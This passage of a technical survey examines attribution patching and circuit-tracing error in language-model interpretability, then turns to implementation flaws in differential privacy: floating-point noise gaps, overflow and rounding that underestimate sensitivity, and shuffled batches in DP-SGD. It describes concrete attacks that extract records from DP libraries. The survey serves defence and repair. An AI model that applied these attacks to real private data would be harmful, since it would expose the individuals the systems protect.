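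The curvature term for the whole network needs only one more backward pass, because the program computes the second derivative in the direction of the patch without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang's *reliability score* is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate, so a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They also correct the estimate by adding the curvature term to it. For large patches, they divide the path into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

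In the softmax example, the reliability score is 5, which is a clear warning, but the one-step correction hardly helps. Using five steps gives an estimate of −0.950, fairly close to the true value of −0.880.

The table shows the error before and after a five-step correction. Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest measured effects and divided it by the range of measured effects. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, giving an end year later than a start year, and completing a factual statement. A dash marks a combination without a five-step result.

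| Model | Parameters | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 18.1% → 3.0% | 44.1% → 23.3% | – |
| Pythia | 410 million | 22.3% → 18.0% | 35.7% → 21.5% | 68.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 14.8% → 2.9% | – | 41.6% → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.5% → 6.6% | – | 51.7% → 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 19.8% → 3.5% | 19.5% → 6.5% | 53.2% → 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | – | – | 60.8% → 56.9% |

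The error depends more on the task than on model size. The correction works well for names in most models but removes little of the error for facts. In Pythia, however, a single-step correction more than doubled the error on names, to 47.5%, because the patch was too large for one step.

Part of the remaining error probably has a source other than the linear approximation. With enough steps, both the stepwise correction and Integrated Gradients should converge to the measured effect. On facts, five corrected steps left an error of 64.4% for Pythia and 40.7% for the smaller Gemma, while ten steps of Integrated Gradients left 63.9% and 40.6%. The two methods agree with each other but not with the measurement. For Pythia on names, increasing Integrated Gradients from 10 steps to 35 didn't reduce the error, which went from 17.3% to 18.5%.

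The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning. In a test on Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

The correction mostly made small changes to the recovered circuits. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect on the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, and the corrected version found all 20. On the years task, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five from 70.1% to 83.2%. Rankings of all the heads hardly changed.

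Zhang and Wang also scored whole circuits on a public benchmark. On both of its measures, the five-step version beat attribution patching and a faster form of Integrated Gradients in five of six settings.

### Why the cubic bound is not a certificate

The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, a bound like those used in numerical analysis, but nobody knows L₃ for a trained language model. Zhang and Wang estimated it by computing second derivatives at the start, middle and end of each patch and taking the fastest change they saw. They then compared the resulting bound with the error left after a one-step correction.

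| Model | Cases | Bound held | Median ratio of bound to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,877 | 82.4% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4,152 | 95.0% | 7.6 |

With the true constant, the bound would always hold. The estimate can be too low but not too high, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge, because second derivatives may change faster between the three points or in directions that the program didn't test. Power iteration has the same defect when a certifier uses it to estimate a Lipschitz constant. The bound is typically several times larger than the error, but it can still fail where the second derivatives change unusually sharply. In GPT-2, the bound's failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated constants were largest.

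A user can't tell which bounds have failed without measuring the true effects, and the approximation was meant to avoid those measurements. A real certificate would need an upper limit on how fast the second derivatives change along the entire patch. Interval arithmetic could provide one in principle, but in a deep network that limit would probably be far too large to be useful. For a single component, running the patch is simpler and measures the effect directly.

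### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Each exact measurement also reveals the error of one estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to improve the estimates that have no exact measurement, just as an a posteriori bound uses computed results.

On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. The method therefore measures a small sample of components, chosen to include both large and small estimates, and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.90, it would add 0.03, whereas the one large error would raise the mean to 0.245. The rest of the budget is spent measuring the components with the largest estimates.

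With 256 measurements per layer on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to measure the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so a second version measures each component's average error on earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new ones. For factual statements, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on two Qwen models, without any measurements on the new prompts. For names, it increased the error by 52% on one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the earlier measurements had favoured components with large estimates.

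Neither version limits the error for any particular unmeasured component. On a single prompt, the correction made almost no difference to finding the ten largest effects, because measuring the components with the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

### Exact attributions for a substitute network

*Circuit tracing* avoids linear estimates by changing the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a *replacement model* by substituting a *cross-layer transcoder* for the layers of neurons in a language model. The transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of those layers using *features*, units that are mostly inactive and that people can often interpret. Each feature takes the model's state at one layer as input and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

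To study a particular prompt, they also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, and freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors that keep activations at a normal size. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contributions add up exactly, so there is no truncation error, but substitution error remains because the attributions describe a different network.

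On that prompt, this *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms make up the difference. If a layer's true output is 5 and the transcoder gives 4, the error term is 1. On another prompt, the true output might be 7 and the transcoder's 4.5, so adding the old error term would give 5.5 instead of 7. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input.

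Without error terms or freezing, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, which made agreement less likely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the study's own prompts, so an agreement figure for one use can't be assumed to hold for another.

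Reconstruction errors are also substantial, at about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the transcoder use more features in layers that are harder to reproduce, but still left 27% of the variance unexplained in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the hardest middle layers, where another method left more than 40% unexplained, it reduced that figure by less than two percentage points.

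These errors accumulate along a path. Ameisen and colleagues calculate two scores for each graph of contributions. The *completeness score*, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom, is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error terms, the traceable share falls to 0.64 after two steps.

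Matching outputs also doesn't show that the two networks work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change inside both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The effects differed most in size, and larger transcoders widened that difference, so adding features doesn't steadily reduce the substitution error.

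An error term has no inputs in the graph, so every explanation that reaches one stops there. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its choice of "B" to a feature active on option B. The graph didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step affected the answer through the attention weights. Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error would leave this gap, since the method treats those weights as fixed.

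## Differential privacy as implemented in machine learning

Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic or a trained model can reveal about any one person in the data. The guarantee depends on random noise with an exact distribution. Since 2012, researchers have documented how programs depart from that ideal, longer than for any other guarantee covered so far.

Two datasets are *adjacent* if they differ in one person's record. A randomized program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

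Pr[output on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output on D′ is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows a small probability, often 10^-5 or less, that the limit fails. The usual method adds noise in proportion to the *sensitivity*, which is the most that one person's record can change the exact answer. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, gives δ = 0 if its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.

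Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with a disease, and an attacker knows that the exact count is 101 if Alice has it and 100 if not. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1, and ε = 0.5 requires a noise scale of 2. The published number is above 101 with probability 50% if Alice has the disease and 30% if not, a ratio of 1.65, or e^0.5. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 62% sure from this one answer.

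When δ = 0, every output that is possible with one dataset must also be possible with the other, because an output possible with only one would reveal which dataset was used.

### Gaps in the noise

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives an extreme example in which the noise added to a count is always an even number. If the exact count is either 100 or 101, an odd answer proves that it is 101, however large the noise is. Floating-point noise has a similar flaw in its last digits.

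The textbook method for generating Laplace noise draws a random number between 0 and 1, takes its logarithm, multiplies by the scale and picks a random sign. The first number comes from an evenly spaced grid, but the logarithm spaces the results unevenly. The noise therefore skips some floating-point numbers and lands on others several times. Adding the noise to a count of 0 leaves gaps in different places than adding it to a count of 1. With ε = 1/3, Mironov found two numbers just above 1.5, 2^-52 apart, one of which could come only from a count of 0 and the other only from a count of 1.

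For noise scales up to 3, at least 35% of the answers from a count of 0 could not have come from a count of 1. More noise doesn't help. With a scale of one million, which should give an ε of 0.000001, a single answer still distinguished counts of 100 and 101 almost 40% of the time. An attacker can therefore make many queries while adding almost nothing to the total ε. Mironov rebuilt a database of 18,000 records through PINQ, an early private query system, by counting the records with a given prefix. This took fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 0.000001. The attack used only ordinary counting queries and the last digits of the answers, with no crafted data. All four general-purpose systems available at the time had the flaw.

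Two obvious repairs fail. The first rounds the noise to a coarse grid, such as multiples of 2^-32, before adding it. If two exact answers differ by half a grid step, they share no possible outputs, so a single output reveals which answer produced it. The second fills all the gaps in the noise but leaves the noisy answer unrounded. Mironov warned against this too, but ten years later *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP were vulnerable because they had improved their noise generators without rounding the result.

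As in Voráček and Hein's attack on randomized smoothing, the last digits of a noisy answer can reveal the exact count. Adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of 2^-53, the spacing of double-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1. Adding noise to 0 returns the noise itself, which can have finer digits, so an answer with such digits proves that the exact count was not 1. With a noise scale of 1, about 25% of the answers from a count of 0 have them.

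### Repairing the noise

Mironov's repair, the *snapping mechanism*, rounds the answer after adding the noise, so that the possible outputs are the same for every dataset. It rounds to a multiple of the smallest power of 2 that is at least the noise scale. In the hospital example, it rounds the noisy count to an even number, which adds an error of at most 1. It also caps answers at a chosen limit. With a limit of one million, the proved ε rises from 0.5 by less than a billionth.

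Haney and colleagues avoid the coarse grid by combining exact sampling with interval arithmetic. Their program picks random bits that narrow an interval between 0 and 1, and computes an interval that must contain the corresponding noisy answer. If both ends of that second interval round to the same floating-point number, the program returns that number. Otherwise, it draws more bits. The result has the same distribution as an exact Laplace draw around the true answer, rounded once.

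In a test of 20 million draws, about 98% finished after one round of 63 bits, and none needed more than two rounds. The program produced 30,000 draws per second, fast enough for published statistics. Training a model privately requires a separate draw for every parameter at every step. At the same speed, one step for a model with 100 million parameters would take almost an hour without parallel computing.

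Another option is *discrete noise*, which takes only whole-number multiples of a fixed unit. Google's library uses it, but according to Haney and colleagues, the user has to choose the precision in advance, and the guarantee includes a small δ. *Are We There Yet?* showed in 2021 that discrete samplers can also leak information through their running time. If drawing a larger number takes longer, an attacker who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it.

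### Sums that change by too much

Even perfect noise gives too little privacy if the program underestimates the sensitivity. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found this error in essentially every library for differential privacy. The libraries used the sensitivity of an exact sum, but the sum a computer calculates can change by much more.

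The simplest cause is overflow. An 8-bit counter holds numbers from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. If 255 people each contribute 1, adding one more person changes the sum by 255 instead of 1.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and eleven people have values between 1.04 and 1.06. Changing one value should change the sum by at most 0.02. If each of the first ten values is 1.04, they add up to exactly 10.4. An eleventh value of 1.04 gives 11.44, which rounds to 11.4, while 1.06 gives 11.46, which rounds to 11.5. The rounded sum therefore changes by 0.1, five times the ideal sensitivity. Noise chosen for ε = 1 then guarantees only ε = 5, and the limit on the probability ratio rises from 2.7 to 148.

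The table shows how far the true sensitivity exceeded the ideal in the constructions by Casacuberta and colleagues, and which libraries each attack works on.

| Cause | Data | True sensitivity relative to ideal | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 131,073 values, 64-bit integers | about 131,000 times | IBM |
| One rounding | n values in a narrow range | n − 1 times | Google, IBM, OpenDP, Chorus |
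| Repeated rounding | 1.1 billion values, double precision | 33 times | Google, IBM, OpenDP, Chorus, PINQ |
| Different order of records | 25 million values, single precision | 8.4 million times | Google, IBM, OpenDP, Chorus, PINQ |

The repeated-rounding attack on PINQ ran out of memory before it finished, so it remains possible only in principle. More careful summation methods don't prevent the single-rounding failure, because the final sum still has to fit the number format.

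In one experiment, Casacuberta and colleagues guessed which of two adjacent datasets a program had used and were wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs. If the program's true ε had been 0.5, no attacker could have expected to be right more than 62% of the time.

The datasets were unlikely to occur naturally, but some query systems let an analyst choose a function to apply to each record before the sum, and that function can turn an ordinary dataset into an artificial one like these. It gives everyone else values that suit the attack and makes the target's value depend on the secret. Systems that accept queries from outsiders are therefore at much greater risk than one-off publications. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that a custom loss function could extend the attack to private model training, where short number formats would make it work with very little data, but they did not test this.

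### Repairing the sensitivity

If the number of records is public, a program can check in advance that no possible sum will overflow. If it is secret, the program can cut the dataset off at a fixed length. Randomly shuffling the records before summing them prevents an attacker from exploiting their order.

A standard error bound can be used to correct the sensitivity of a floating-point sum for rounding. The computed sums of two neighboring datasets can differ by at most the ideal sensitivity plus the largest rounding error of each sum. For a million records added from left to right, the worst-case bound requires about 0.02% more noise in double precision. In single precision, it would require more than 100,000 times as much noise, so the program would need a better summation method or a higher-precision format.

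A third approach converts the values to whole numbers, sums them exactly, adds discrete noise and converts the result back. Converting the values causes an error comparable to that of ordinary floating-point summation, but this error doesn't affect the privacy proof.

Casacuberta and colleagues told the libraries' maintainers about the flaws before publishing, and all the maintainers indicated that they were working on fixes. The researchers, who belong to the OpenDP team, were already changing their own library.

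### Private training and its batches

Developers usually train a neural network by *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The private version, DP-SGD, changes how each step uses the batch:

1. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add normal noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate.
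4. Use the noisy sum to adjust the weights.

The second step caps the sensitivity at C. Choosing the batches at random adds protection, because an attacker doesn't know which training steps used a particular person's data.

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes *Poisson subsampling*, in which every example joins every batch independently with a fixed small probability. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, which introduced DP-SGD in 2016, acknowledged this difference, and it became common to train with shuffled batches but report the ε for Poisson subsampling. The reported ε is therefore calculated for a different procedure from the one used in training.

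The proof doesn't apply to shuffled batches because the batches depend on each other. If an attacker can tell that 99 places in a batch of 100 belong to other people, the target must have the last one. With independent draws, knowing who else is in a batch reveals nothing about the target.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case that exploits this. Every example except the target contributes −1 to its batch, and the target contributes either 1 or nothing. Before noise, each batch of 100 sums to −100, except the target's batch, which sums to −98 or −99, so the attacker looks for an unusually high sum.

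One analysis considered a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10^-6. At σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson subsampling but above 10.994 for shuffling. The limit on the probability ratio is therefore about 7 for Poisson subsampling and at least 59,000 for shuffling. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. Shuffling's ε is still at least eight times larger, but the privacy is strong either way.

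Shuffled training has a valid guarantee, since shuffling the examples can't make privacy worse than using them in a fixed order. For σ = 0.5, a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997. The true ε for shuffling therefore lies between 10.994 and 10.997, so in this setting shuffling adds almost no protection over a fixed order.

### What audits measured

These figures describe a worst case, so researchers have also measured leakage directly. In a *privacy audit*, researchers train a model many times, with and without a target example, and an attacker guesses each time whether the target was included. The researchers then compute upper confidence limits on the attacker's rates of false alarms and missed targets. If these limits are 5% and 50%, respectively, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln((1 − 0.5)/0.05), or about 2.3.

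*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited a simplified version of DP-SGD, in which the attacker controls every gradient, under 101 combinations of settings from two published studies. In two-thirds of the settings, the measured leakage was substantially above the ε for Poisson subsampling. The largest gap was for a language model, with a claimed ε of 3.00 and a measured ε of 12.73.

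They also trained small networks to recognise clothing, using shuffled batches of 100. The table compares the claimed ε with the audit results for three attackers. All three see the noisy result of every step and can choose the target's gradient.

| Claimed ε | Target's gradient only | One more gradient per batch | All gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | below 1.0 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 2.0 | below 2.0 | 4.66 | 5.18 |
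| 4.0 | below 4.0 | 5.78 | 6.43 |

The weakest attacker found no violation, even though the reported guarantee was false. The extra gradients help an attacker by making the target's batch stand out. Batch size also affected the result in a separate test with a claimed ε of 1.0, where the attacker with one extra gradient per batch measured an ε of 3.46 for batches of 100 but only 0.96 for batches of 1,000.

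Small changes to the shuffling code can increase the leakage further. Some programs shuffle only within a limited buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle the batches. For a claimed ε of 0.1, audits measured an ε of 0.29 when the buffer held a tenth of the data and 1.00 when batches were formed before shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues found the mistake of forming batches before shuffling in 2.6% of the relevant files in public code for non-private training.

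### Why a low measurement is not a guarantee

Developers have good reason to hope that real leakage is lower than the proved bound. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results in which private training reached about 60% accuracy with an ε of 1 but needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%. An ε of 8 allows a probability ratio of about 3,000.

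For standard DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling, the actual privacy loss is usually not far below the proved bound. Modi and colleagues report that audits in a broad range of settings have come within about 30% of it. They then built a variant that filters out examples that are outliers under the privately trained model. This variant has the same proved bound as the standard method, but audits that plant a suspicious image measured an ε close to 0.

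An audit can establish only a lower bound on ε, because it tries particular attacks on particular data, while the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of adjacent datasets and every possible attack. A low result may therefore mean that the program is private or that the attack was weak. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a formal guarantee and expect the measured value to rise as auditors develop better attacks.

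Audits are useful for finding errors, since a measured ε above the claimed one refutes the claim at the stated confidence level. They can also help a developer judge the risk from a realistic attacker, who may see only the finished model. But if the proof assumes Poisson subsampling and the program shuffles the data instead, the proof doesn't apply, even if the audit measures an ε of zero.

### Has practice changed?

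Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, write that most practical implementations still shuffle the data but report privacy as if they used Poisson subsampling. Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, is an exception. By default, it replaces the usual data loader with one that uses Poisson subsampling, so the sampling matches the reported ε (*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, 2026).

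Poisson subsampling is inconvenient for large models because it needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size. Some software has to recompile the program whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed sizes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) solves both problems by preparing the batches in advance on many machines at once and setting a maximum size. The program fills smaller batches with dummy examples that have no effect, and removes examples at random from the few that are too large. The privacy analysis accounts for this removal.

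With the same amount of noise, models trained with Poisson subsampling performed about as well as those trained with shuffling. When each method had to meet the same small ε under its own analysis, Poisson subsampling did better, even though the analysis for shuffling was optimistic. Correct sampling therefore takes engineering work and preparation time but sacrifices almost no accuracy. Developers lose more accuracy if they keep shuffling and add enough noise to make their claimed ε true.

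Newer methods are designed to combine the convenience of shuffling with a proof as strong as the one for Poisson subsampling. One of them, *balanced iteration subsampling*, assigns each example to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) reports that this gives stronger privacy than Poisson subsampling across realistic settings, and about the same when the noise is very large.

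Changing the sampling method does not remove the need for substantial noise. For one shuffled pass over the data in 10,000 steps, Ertan and van Dijk's theorem implies that if the noise multiplier σ is below about 0.23, there is an attacker whose false-alarm and missed-target rates add up to at most about 55%, compared with 100% for random guessing. They prove a similar limit for Poisson subsampling, and their result also applies to balanced iteration subsampling when each example is used in only one step.
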